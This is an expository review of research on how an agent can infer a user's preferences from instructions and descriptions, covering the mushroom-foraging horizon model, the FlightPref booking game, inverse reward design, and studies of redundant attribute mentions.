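With a horizon of 1, she considers only the patch in front of her. As the horizon grows, that patch matters less. She chooses her words by the noisily rational rule, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$.

She expects a literal listener. Told to take a particular mushroom, he takes it whenever it is there and otherwise picks at random. Told what one attribute is worth, he usually picks the mushroom that looks best on that attribute alone. Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). For four true or helpful things she might say, the model gives these rewards per decision:

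| Utterance | Present reward ($H=1$) | Future reward | Average at $H=2$ | Average at $H=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction gets the tourist the best mushroom in view, a spotted red one, but that kind grows in only 28 of the 84 patches. He has to guess in the others, and he takes a spotted red mushroom even when the same patch has a better green one. Green mushrooms grow in 64 of the patches, so at a horizon of 4 the guide does best to talk about green, even though no green mushroom is in view. At a horizon of 2, a warning about blue is a good compromise because it helps in this patch and in many others.

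Sumers and colleagues' simulated speaker followed the same progression, from the spotted red mushroom to blue and then to green. Over all 84 patches, speakers who could only give instructions earned the highest possible average, 1.75 points, at a horizon of 1. Speakers who could only describe did better at longer horizons. Instructions do better relative to descriptions when each patch holds more mushrooms, because one attribute is often not enough to identify the best of many.

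The table leaves out exaggeration, but a speaker who cares only about reward has no reason to avoid it. The false claim "Spotted is +2" would raise the present reward from 0.82 to 0.99.

The $\alpha$ of Lin and colleagues is the chance that an utterance serves only the present choice, whereas the similar-looking weight $1/H$ is how much the present choice counts in an utterance that may also serve later ones. A speaker with a horizon of 2 can warn about blue partly because a blue mushroom is in view. Lin and colleagues' description term cannot capture that, because it does not depend on the options.

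### Known, assumed and inferred horizons

A pragmatic listener works backward from the guide's words to her preference weights. If he knows her horizon, he can use

$$P(w \mid u, C, H) \propto P_S(u \mid w, C, H)\,P(w)$$

A booking agent rarely knows this. It could assume a horizon, and Sumers and colleagues consider listeners that always assume 1 or always assume 4. Or it could treat the horizon as one more unknown and add up over the possibilities:

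$$P(w \mid u, C) \propto \sum_H P_S(u \mid w, C, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the listener doesn't know whether green is worth 2 and red nothing, as above, or the other way round, and thinks the two equally likely. The spotted red mushroom is the best in view either way. The guide can tell him to take the spotted red mushroom or the spotted green one, or she can say "green is +2" or "red is +2". With $\beta$ at 10, the value Sumers and colleagues use in their simulations, and equal odds on horizons of 1 and 4 for the listener who infers it, the results are:

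| Listener | Belief that red is the valuable color after "take the spotted red mushroom" | After "red is +2" |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 50% | 49% |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 84% | 99.9% |
| Infers the horizon | 51% | 99% |

The listener who assumes a horizon of 1 learns nothing about color from the instruction, because the guide would almost certainly have given it under either hypothesis. The listener who assumes a horizon of 4 doesn't expect an instruction, since a guide thinking that far ahead would usually give a description instead. But an instruction is more likely if red is valuable, because spotted red would then be the best of all nine kinds and worth naming for later patches too, so he becomes fairly sure that red is valuable.

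If the guide was only thinking of the first patch, that confidence is misplaced. Suppose green is the valuable color, and the tourist later has to choose between a solid red and a solid green mushroom. The listener who assumed a horizon of 4 takes the red one and earns nothing. A literal listener has no instruction that applies, so they pick at random and earn 1 point on average.

The listener who infers the horizon avoids most of this error because the form of the utterance is evidence about the guide's horizon. His probability that the guide had a horizon of 4 drops from 50 to 4 percent after the instruction but rises to 99 percent after "red is +2", and he generalizes accordingly.

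Sumers and colleagues give a fuller version of the example, in which the listener considers six horizons and every possible set of weights. In the first patch, he chooses the same mushroom whether he is told to take the spotted red one or told that spots are valuable. The instruction suggests a short horizon, so he draws only weak conclusions about what makes the mushroom good. The description suggests a horizon longer than 1 and tells him that the spots make it good.

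Descriptions also tell this listener something about the attributes the speaker left out. After "green is +2", the listener thinks it unlikely that any texture is worth as much as 2 points in either direction, since a helpful speaker would have been more likely to mention it. But the listener doesn't fully trust the stated number. After "spotted is +1", the listener still thinks spots could well be worth 2, because the modeled speaker is free to say false things. Sumers and colleagues suggest making the speaker also prefer true statements to some degree, which would allow stronger inferences from descriptions.

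*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated what happens when a listener misjudges the speaker's horizon. The speaker always had a horizon of 1, and the pragmatic listener assumed horizons from 1 to 10. A pragmatic listener who assumed the right horizon earned more in future patches than a literal listener, but one who assumed a longer horizon overgeneralized and did worse. A listener who initially treated horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 as equally likely drew more conservative conclusions and avoided this loss.

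The simulated speaker otherwise behaved exactly as the listener expected, so the simulation isolates the effect of a wrong horizon. The simulation doesn't show how often real speakers would cause the problem. When people played the guide, even a listener that always assumed a horizon of 4 did better than a literal one.

### The risk of treating people as teachers

A listener who assumes a long horizon treats the speaker as a teacher. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that when an agent can't tell whether someone is teaching, wrongly assuming that they are is more dangerous than wrongly assuming that they aren't. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and tries to learn whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a person who wants to teach the robot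 always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement. It should raise that probability to two thirds if it assumes she was simply walking, and to one if it assumes she was teaching. Under the teaching assumption, the robot may learn a rule that doesn't exist from someone who just happened to prefer the pavement that day.

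Milli and Dragan prove that the asymmetry is general. Let $h_0$ be a person who acts directly on her objective and $r_0$ the robot that responds best to her. Let $h_1$ be a person who adapts her behavior to $r_0$ and does at least as well with it as $h_0$ does, and let $r_1$ be the robot that responds best to $h_1$. If person and robot share the payoff $U$, then

$$U(h_1, r_1) \geq U(h_1, r_0) \geq U(h_0, r_0) \geq U(h_0, r_1)$$

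The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds best to the kind of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because the teacher improves on ordinary behavior. So mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person ($h_1$ with $r_0$) is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher ($h_0$ with $r_1$), whatever the task.

They then tested the robots on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved through a grid where each of three tile colors was either safe or carried a points penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. As the theory predicts, the teaching robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the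 teaching robot with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone given a reason to teach does so as the model predicts. The teaching model was a better fit than the ordinary one for only 70 percent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the teaching robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

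Sumers and colleagues cite this work and propose inferring the horizon to reduce the risk. The agent then keeps both possibilities open instead of deciding in advance whether its user is teaching. In the mushroom example, this lowers the mistaken belief about red from 84 to 51 percent.

Milli and Dragan had already tried a similar repair, with less success. They gave the teaching robot a model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behavior. This mixed model predicted people's moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They prove that a model can predict behavior better without being better for inferring the reasons behind it. In their nine-observation example, one model makes the observed behavior four times as likely as another does, but gives the true objectives a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148.

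The horizon listener can easily tell an instruction from a description, which gives it an advantage over the grid robot, since a path across a grid may look much the same whether or not the walker is teaching. Sumers and colleagues also use a weaker baseline, a literal listener who learns nothing about preferences from an instruction. Milli and Dragan's literal robot already infers preferences from what people do, so its nearest counterpart in the mushroom model is the listener who assumes a horizon of 1.

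### What an inferred horizon assumes

The reply works only if users choose between instructions and descriptions according to how far ahead they are thinking. If a user gives instructions out of habit, she will seem to be thinking only about the near term, and her agent will learn less than it could. Inferring too much is worse than inferring too little. Someone who says "early flights are awful" on the night before a party may mean only tomorrow's flight, but her remark sounds like a lasting preference.

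Users can also say outright how long a request should last. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that helps coding agents learn from corrections, treats "be detailed this time" as applying to the current task and leaves an earlier preference for concise answers in place. The mushroom model has no cues like "this time", so the only sign of the horizon is what the guide chooses to say.

The agent also has to know that the user could have described her preferences. Without the two descriptions, the instruction in the mushroom example lowers the probability of a horizon of 4 only from 50 to 41 percent, and belief that red is valuable rises to 59 percent. A travel site has the same problem if its users can only select a flight. Their choices are still evidence of their preferences, but the form of the request no longer helps to show how far those preferences extend.

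Finally, the speaker and listener need the same expectations about future options. In the simulations, both know that any of the 84 patches may come next. A user who flies mostly on short routes may say that legroom doesn't matter. An agent that expects to book long flights for her will apply this too broadly, even if it has correctly inferred that she was describing a lasting preference.

No agent will model the user perfectly, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors about her preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, however, since it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

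The encouraging result is a bound. If $\theta^*$ are the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true behavior} \,\|\, \text{assumed behavior})\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed probabilities of a person's actions are from the true ones, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues found that small modeling errors did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward in gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, where they tested simulated biases and one derived from human demonstrations.

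This bound is unreliable for a single booking because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights best fits the data, and one request for the JetBlue flight isn't enough to identify it. Summing over horizons can also break the log-concavity condition, even if the speaker at each horizon satisfies it.

### A stated objective as evidence

An agent has to judge how much to infer beyond what the user said, even when she writes out her objective in full instead of giving a brief instruction. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward function doesn't mention lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may later drive through lava.

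They propose that the robot treat the stated reward as an observation about the true one, made with a particular environment in view. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote down, $w$ the weights she really has, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind, they assume that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R_w(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M]\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the path the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. She is likely to write down a reward function if it leads to behavior she really wants in the environment she has considered. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to estimate $w$. Since there was no lava in $\tilde M$, every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behavior there, and her silence about it tells the robot nothing.

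A booking agent could reason in the same way. Suppose a user writes "always book the cheapest flight" after looking at a list of daytime flights. Her rule works for that list whether or not she minds leaving at three in the morning. If the cheapest flight on a later list leaves at three, the agent should assume it doesn't know whether she minds, even though her rule covers that flight.

Sumers and colleagues show that their pragmatic listener with a known horizon performs inverse reward design, with an utterance in place of a reward function. Inverse reward design assumes that the engineer designs for a single known environment. The horizon relaxes this assumption, since a speaker may be thinking about situations that neither she nor the listener has seen yet. She can also mention things that aren't present, such as a rare poisonous mushroom. Both methods depend on the alternatives the person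 is assumed to have had. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know which reward functions the designer could have stated and what behavior each would produce.

The robot's uncertainty about the reward helps only if the robot accounts for it when planning. If it maximizes expected reward, it acts as though the average of its beliefs were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible weights. In their simulations, this cautious robot usually avoided lava that a robot that took the stated reward literally crossed, even when the designer had not built a way to recognize lava. All the methods did worse when the designer based her reward on a classifier that sorted terrain into familiar categories. The literal robot was then fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target. The cautious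 robot's inference was harder because the categories were not a linear function of its sensor readings.

This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Likewise, the booking agent would skip the three o'clock flight even for a user who would happily take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect this uncertainty to be better used for asking follow-up questions, and the booking agent would need to ask only one, about early departures.

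More observations from different settings also help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment and combines these functions as evidence about one underlying reward. This was less work for the designers and led to better performance than writing a single function for all the environments. A system could combine a user's instructions about different lists of flights in the same way, interpreting each instruction against the list she was looking at.

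## Experiments in which people instruct an agent

In 2022, Lin et al. and Sumers et al. each tested their model on messages from people. Both gave participants made-up preferences, asked them to help someone else make good choices under those preferences, and measured how much of the preferences a listener model could recover from the messages. In the flight experiment, participants typed whatever they liked. In the mushroom experiment, they picked messages from menus, and the researchers varied how many later decisions the advice had to help with.

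### The FlightPref game

Lin and colleagues called their game and its dataset FlightPref. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted only those who had played attentively in a 15-minute trial. They paired the workers at random, with one playing a customer with hidden flight preferences and the other playing the customer's new assistant. The researchers asked customers to imagine that they might have to spell out their wishes at first, but that they hoped the assistant would learn to book flights without their help.

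A customer's preferences were eight weights, four for airlines (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest) and one each for price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, and time between landing and the customer's meeting. The weights stayed the same for all six rounds of a game. In the first round, both players saw three flights, and the customer typed a message about the one that scored best under her weights. In each later round, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could guess which one she wanted or ask for another message. After a wrong guess, the customer had to write a message about the correct flight.

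A correct guess earned 25 points, a request for help lost 20 and a wrong guess lost 100. Workers received 4 dollars for six games, which took about half an hour, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. Guessing correctly instead of asking for help was therefore worth 45 points, or 36 cents, nearly a tenth of the base pay for the session. This gave customers good reason to write more than was needed to book the first flight.

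The players produced 2,568 messages in 813 games, about three per game. Most messages were short. One customer wrote only "jetblue one", and another wrote "anything but american". Other customers tried to convey as many of their weights as they could, but even they rarely explained how they would trade one attribute against another.

Since every customer played for the same rewards, the data don't measure how much people reveal when they are only trying to book a flight. A single-round version of the game would have been a useful comparison. Real customers might say less about their lasting preferences, so a listener would have less evidence from their wording than it had here.

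Assigning the preferences let the researchers score every inference exactly, but it also affected how customers wrote. One wrote that "price and number of stops are a bad factor for me", which reads like someone translating a list of numbers into words. Real travelers have no such list. They may also care about something the game left out, such as legroom, or not know what they want until they see the flights.

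The assigned preferences were often unusual, too. Lin and colleagues drew each weight at random from five equally likely values, two of them positive, so about 40 percent of customers preferred higher fares. A real booking agent could assume that most people like to save money, so it might need less information from each message.

### Accuracy on new flights

Lin and colleagues set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation because their players had communicated most effectively. This probably made the test easier, because an assistant scores well by guessing correctly without much help, so the customers in these games probably wrote clearer messages than most.

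After each message, the researchers used the model's updated estimate of the weights to pick a flight from each of 1,000 randomly generated lists of three. Held-out accuracy was the share of these picks that were best under the customer's true weights. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Human assistants chose from only one new list at a time, so they have no score on the 1,000 lists.

| Listener | Held-out accuracy |
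|---|---|
| Choice only | 52.8% |
| Wording only | 57.8% |
| Choice and wording combined | 59.1% |
| Oracle that knows one weight | 43.0% |
| Oracle that knows two weights | 51.5% |
| Oracle that knows three weights | 60.2% |
| Oracle that knows four weights | 64.7% |
| Oracle that picks the better reading each round | 62.9% |

The oracles in the middle of the table are given the exact values of some randomly chosen weights and no information about the rest. The combined model did about as well as an oracle given three of the eight weights. It had only rough information, but about many weights, and customers tended to mention the ones that mattered most to them.

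Lin and colleagues emphasize the combined model's gain of 6.3 percentage points over the choice-only model. Compared with the wording-only model, taking the available flights into account added only 1.3 points on average. That difference was statistically significant, but most of what the combined model learned could be learned from the words alone.

The choice-only result understates how much a choice can reveal about a customer's preferences, because the model wasn't given the flight the customer wanted. It inferred the flight from her message with a base listener that was right only 74 percent of the time, so in about a quarter of rounds it inferred her preferences from the wrong flight.

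To measure the effect of misunderstood requests, Lin and colleagues excluded every round in which the base listener picked the wrong flight. After six messages, the combined model's lead over the wording-only model grew by 4 points to 6. Misunderstood requests therefore partly explain the small gain of 1.3 points, and the options might add more in a system that knew for certain which flight the user had chosen. A booking site could avoid most of these errors by having the user click on her flight as well as describe it.

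Under the game's scoring, an assistant that guessed correctly 59.1 percent of the time would lose an average of 26 points per guess, compared with 20 points for asking. Counting only the current round, guessing is worthwhile when the assistant is at least 64 percent sure. An agent with the combined model's accuracy should therefore book without asking only when it is unusually confident about a flight on the list. It would have even more reason to ask early in a game, when the answer could help with several later bookings.

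### Early messages and later choices

The combined model's advantage over the choice-only model was generally largest after the first few messages of a game and then shrank, while its advantage over the wording-only model generally grew as the game went on.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to what customers tended to say. Early messages usually mentioned the attributes with the most extreme weights. Someone who writes "anything but american" reveals a strong dislike, while her choice of a Delta flight could have many explanations. But customers often repeated the same attributes in later rounds, and a second complaint about American adds little information.

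A customer's choice from a new list of flights can reveal a preference even when her message adds little. Suppose she has already said that she loves JetBlue, and the next list has two JetBlue flights, one cheap and one that lands well before her meeting. If she asks for JetBlue again and adds just enough to pick out the earlier flight, her choice shows how she trades price against time, even if she never mentions price. In one round of the experiment, the choice-only model inferred that the customer liked to arrive early, although her message didn't mention arrival time. The wording-only model learned about price and stops from the same message, and the combined model learned about all three.

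However, an agent learns only a little about a customer's weights from each choice. With eight weights and five possible values for each, there are 390,625 possible customers. Six choices from lists of three can produce only 729 different patterns, so each pattern fits at least 535 customers on average. Many of those customers would choose alike on most new lists, so an agent can do well without identifying the exact weights.

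The evidence for this change over time is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. The combined model was significantly better than the choice-only model after any number of messages, but significantly better than the wording-only model only after five or more. Fewer than 25 rounds had five messages and fewer than 25 had six, so the researchers grouped them together.

The late results also come from a non-random subset of the customers who produced the early ones, because a game reached five or six messages only if the assistant kept asking for help or guessing wrong. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from comparing different pairs of players. Lin and colleagues based their explanation on reading the messages. Testing it directly would have required every customer to write a message in every round.

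### When each reading works better

The oracle that picked the better reading of the messages each round beat the combined model by 3.8 points, because some messages were more useful when read as evidence of a choice and others when read as descriptions of preferences.

The wording-only model had its greatest advantage on long messages, such as one that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american". For that message, its held-out accuracy was 52 points higher than the choice-only model's. The customer also said that she liked long stopovers and didn't want to rush to her meetings, and a single choice among three flights could not have conveyed all of that.

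The choice-only reading had its greatest advantage, 37 points, on "the cheaper the better", even though the phrase sounds like a description of a lasting preference. The phrase mentions only price, but the flight it picks out also differs from the others in airline, stops and arrival time. An agent therefore cannot interpret a message from its grammar alone. It also needs to consider how much the words leave unsaid and how much the available flights could fill in.

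### Comparing a message with its alternatives

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues tested whether it helped to consider what else the customer could have said. Their wording-only model uses a neural network that gives a score $s(u, w)$ for how well a message $u$ fits a set of weights $w$. The standard version turns the scores into the probability that a customer with those weights would choose this message over the alternatives:

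$$P(u \mid w) = \frac{\exp(s(u,w))}{\sum_{u'} \exp(s(u',w))}$$

It then applies Bayes' rule to infer the weights. The simpler version skips the alternative messages and compares sets of weights directly:

$$P(w \mid u) = \frac{\exp(s(u,w))}{\sum_{w'} \exp(s(u,w'))}$$

In an invented example, one customer likes only JetBlue, and another likes both JetBlue and low fares. Each can say "JetBlue" or "cheap". In the simpler version, hearing "JetBlue" leaves the two customers equally likely, because the word fits both equally well. The standard version also accounts for the second customer saying "cheap" half the time, which raises the first customer's probability to two thirds. Silence about price is therefore weak evidence that price doesn't matter to the customer.

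The simpler version reached a held-out accuracy of 53.6 percent. Another version, which the researchers trained from the start to predict weights from messages, reached 52.7 percent. Their full model reached 59.1 percent, which they report as an improvement of 5 to 6 points. But the full model also uses the available flights, which neither simpler version does. A fairer comparison is with the wording-only model, which reached 57.8 percent, an improvement of 4 to 5 points.

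That is still three or four times the benefit of adding the flights. Without the comparison between messages, the words were about as informative as the choices. Sikos and colleagues had found that a literal listener explained people's answers in simple reference games as well as a pragmatic one, but in the flight game, a pragmatic listener clearly outperformed simpler ones on the same messages.

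Part of that advantage may have come from the training rather than from how customers chose their words. The researchers had only a couple of thousand messages to train on, and a model that learns to predict messages from weights can behave differently from one that learns to predict weights from messages. Lin and colleagues found no further improvement when they assumed that customers also thought about how the assistant would interpret their descriptions.

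### The mushroom guides

Every customer in the flight game expected several more bookings, so the game couldn't show whether people speak differently when they expect only one. Sumers and colleagues tested this by having people take the role of the foraging guide from their theoretical model.

The 119 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, were taught the value of each mushroom color and texture. Each participant advised 28 tourists. About a third of the tourists would visit only the patch on the screen (a horizon of 1), and the rest would also visit either one or three patches that the participant could not see (horizons of 2 and 4). Participants knew that they would accompany each tourist only to the first patch, and they never found out which mushrooms the tourists picked.

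For each tourist, the participant clicked a button to either instruct or teach, then completed the message using drop-down menus. There were nine possible instructions, one for each kind of mushroom. To make choosing easier, the researchers reduced the possible descriptions from 30 to 16 by removing statements about the two worthless attributes, red coloring and solid texture, and statements that an attribute was worth nothing.

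After excluding people who failed the comprehension or attention checks, Sumers and colleagues had 2,772 messages from 99 participants. Participants favored instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more than one. Most of the shift happened between horizons of 1 and 2 patches. The change between 2 and 4 was much smaller but still statistically significant.

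Nearly everyone gave both instructions and descriptions. In the detailed breakdown, 93 people gave both (96 in the main text), three gave only instructions and three gave only descriptions. People differed in how often they gave descriptions, but almost all did so more often as the horizon grew. This supports the main assumption behind inferring a speaker's horizon from whether she instructs or describes.

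The design made that pattern easier to find. Participants saw the number of future patches on the screen and had to choose explicitly between instructing and teaching. Someone booking a flight isn't asked to make that choice and may not think about later trips. The experiment shows that people can adapt their messages to the horizon when it is obvious, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

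The menus also removed most of the evidence that an instruction's wording could provide. Every instruction named both a color and a texture, so a guide who wanted the tourist to take a spotted red mushroom had only one way to say it. She couldn't ask for "the red one" or "the spotted one", the way a traveler can ask for "the JetBlue flight" or "the nonstop flight". A listener could therefore learn only from which mushroom the guide chose and from her decision to give an instruction at all.

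### What the listeners learned

Sumers and colleagues gave the messages to several listener models and calculated the future reward each would earn, averaged over all 84 possible patches. A listener that picked at random would earn 0, and one with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75.

The researchers also tested whether the messages helped a learner that could learn from its own experience. For each choice, the learner drew one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and picked the mushroom that looked best under those weights. It then saw a noisy score and updated its beliefs. Regret is the total reward the learner lost over 25 choices by not always picking the best mushroom available, so lower is better.

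| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All four pragmatic listeners earned more than the literal one. The listener that inferred the horizon did best, narrowly beating the one that was given the true horizon. Sumers and colleagues had expected being given the true horizon to help, and they attribute the result to participants who didn't behave exactly as the model predicted. A guide whose tourist had four patches to visit might still think mainly of the first, and only the listener that inferred the horizon could allow for that.

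Assuming a horizon of 4 worked better than assuming a horizon of 1. About two thirds of the tourists had more than one patch to visit, and most messages were descriptions, so the participants were often teaching. This may explain why the result seems to go against Milli and Dragan's warning that it is safer to assume people aren't teaching. In a service whose users mostly wanted help with a single purchase, assuming a horizon of 4 could do worse.

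The pragmatic listeners have a setting for how reliably a guide is assumed to pick the best message. The researchers chose its value using the same 2,772 messages on which they tested the listeners, which could exaggerate the results a little. However, the horizon-inferring listener earned at least 0.85 under all ten values they tried, still more than the literal listener.

The gain came entirely from instructions. The listener that inferred the horizon earned an average of 0.42 more than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

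The gain on instructions is large partly because the baseline is weak. The literal listener learns nothing about preferences from instructions, so any listener that infers preferences from the guide's choice should have an advantage. The listener that assumes a horizon of 1 does infer preferences this way, but it earned only 0.83 over all messages. It probably lost much of the benefit on descriptions, which make little sense coming from a guide who cares only about the present patch.

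The small loss on descriptions has a simpler cause. The pragmatic listener allows for exaggeration, but participants almost always told the truth, even when exaggerating would have helped the tourist more. The attention checks may have encouraged this by treating a true description as the right answer. But they can't have screened out people who would have exaggerated, because they didn't offer exaggerated values.

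Going by these figures, a listener that inferred preferences from instructions but took descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the table. A booking agent could similarly trust a user who says that she dislikes stopovers, and use more elaborate inference only for requests that don't state a preference.

The advice remained useful when the learner could also learn from experience. A single message reduced regret by 16 percent if the learner took it literally and by 21 percent if the learner also inferred the horizon. A learner that already knew the horizon had slightly lower regret than either, perhaps because it was less uncertain at the start. Sumers and colleagues made learning from experience fairly easy in this simulation, and advice would help more if the scores were noisier.

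Some of the literal learner's regret arose because it had to take the mushroom named in an instruction whenever that mushroom was available, even after learning that another was better. This often led to worse choices, because 57 percent of the instructions named a mushroom other than the best kind overall. A guide might reasonably have recommended a solid green mushroom because the first patch had no spotted green ones. A booking agent that treated "the JetBlue flight" as a standing order would make the same mistake whenever a better flight appeared.

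### Later work with the flight data

Both experiments used models that are simple by current standards. The flight listener relied on BERT, an early language model, and the mushroom listener didn't process free text at all. The 59.1 percent accuracy is therefore a baseline from 2022. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer requests, and the test that skipped misunderstood rounds suggests that this alone would make the available flights more useful.

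Peng and colleagues are the clearest example of later researchers who used the real messages. To study which attributes people mention, they turned each list of three flights into two comparisons, pairing the customer's best flight with each of the others. Their system took the best flight directly from the data, which avoided the base listener's errors. But they ignored the order of the rounds, so their results do not show how evidence from choices and wording accumulates over a game. They also measured accuracy as the probability that the learned weights gave to the best option, so their figures are not comparable with those of Lin and colleagues.

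*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also used flight choices, but its simulated customers revealed only which flight they chose. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* used the same task. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) instead gave language models a written statement of what the user wanted, which helped a Llama model more consistently than it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. None of these four studies gave a current language model the real requests together with the flights they referred to and then scored its choices on new lists, so they don't show how far such a model could improve on 59.1 percent.

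## Experiments on why speakers mention some attributes and omit others

A listener that infers preferences from wording assumes that people tend to mention what they care about. Customers in the flight game usually did, but they were trying to teach an assistant. In an ordinary request, a user may name the airline because it singles out the flight, stands out on the screen, or is quick to type, or because she always refers to flights that way. Psycholinguists have studied these other causes for decades, mostly by asking people to describe objects they have no reason to care about.

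### Words the listener did not need

Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, paired people online for a game. One player saw a target among three to five objects of the same type, such as pins, and typed a message to help the other player click on it. Size alone was enough to identify the target on half of the critical trials, and color alone was enough on the other half. The researchers analyzed 2,076 messages, mostly from 58 pairs who finished the game, and counted how often people mentioned both attributes when one was enough.

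People added an unneeded color far more often than an unneeded size. In the fitted regression, the odds of a redundant message were about 34 times as high when color was the unneeded attribute as when size was. Degen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by van Gompel and colleagues, in which people added a redundant color 79 percent of the time and a redundant size 7 percent.

These speakers had no reason to like blue pins, so a listener that took each unneeded "blue" as a sign of preference would have been wrong every time.

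Degen and colleagues explain the pattern by changing one part of the Rational Speech Acts model. In the basic version a word is either true of an object or false. In theirs, each word fits each object to a degree between 0 and 1, and the fit of a phrase is the product of the fits of its words. Suppose that a size word has a fit of 0.8 where it applies and 0.2 where it doesn't, and that a color word has fits of 0.99 and 0.01. The target is a small blue pin, next to a big blue one and a big red one. A literal listener picks the right pin with probability

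$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2+0.2}=0.67 \quad\text{after ``small''}, \qquad \frac{0.792}{0.792+0.198+0.002}=0.80 \quad\text{after ``small blue''.}$$

The paper's table shows a smaller gap, 0.48 against 0.50, which matches the values produced by exponentiating the fits before rescaling them. If the target is the big red pin, "red" alone succeeds with probability 0.98, so adding "big" hardly helps. The speaker adds a color because size words are imprecise. When Degen and colleagues fitted the model to their data, they estimated a fit of 0.88 for color words and 0.79 for size words, and the predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average behavior in each condition.

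"Cheap" is like "small" because what counts as cheap depends on the other fares, while an airline's name is as definite as a color. If the model holds for flights, a user who wants the cheap flight and has no airline preference may still ask for "the cheap JetBlue flight" to make clear which flight they mean.

People also mentioned redundant colors more often when more of the other objects differed in color from the target. Similarly, regardless of her opinion of JetBlue, a user might name the airline more often when the list includes many airlines than when it is mostly JetBlue.

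A mention is therefore stronger evidence that a user cares about an attribute when people who don't care rarely mention it. Suppose that half of all users care about an attribute and always mention it. A mention then raises the probability that a user cares from 50 percent to only 56 percent if the other users mention it 79 percent of the time, but to 93 percent if they mention it 7 percent of the time. These two rates come from experiments with pictures of objects and would differ for flights, but an agent needs some such rate to interpret a mention.

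### Salience, effort and habit

Degen and colleagues review evidence that the rate of redundant mentions varies with the display and the language. The gap between color and size disappeared when van Gompel and colleagues used displays in which size differences were obvious and color differences were barely visible. Rubio-Fernández found that Spanish speakers, who usually put the adjective after the noun, mention redundant colors less often than English speakers do. Two travelers with identical preferences could therefore mention different attributes because they speak different languages or use booking sites with different layouts.

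Rubio-Fernández also found that people mention redundant colors more often for clothes than for geometric shapes. She attributes this to color being generally more useful to know for clothes, and Degen and colleagues add that it matters when deciding what to wear or buy. This explanation is closer to one based on preference, but it concerns what matters to people in general, so it doesn't show that a particular speaker cares more about color than others do.

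The evidence on effort is mixed. In Degen and colleagues' first two experiments, penalizing longer messages did not improve the model. In a third, people chose between names such as "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", and used the specific name less often when it was longer than the alternative. Participants typed their messages, as most users of a booking agent do.

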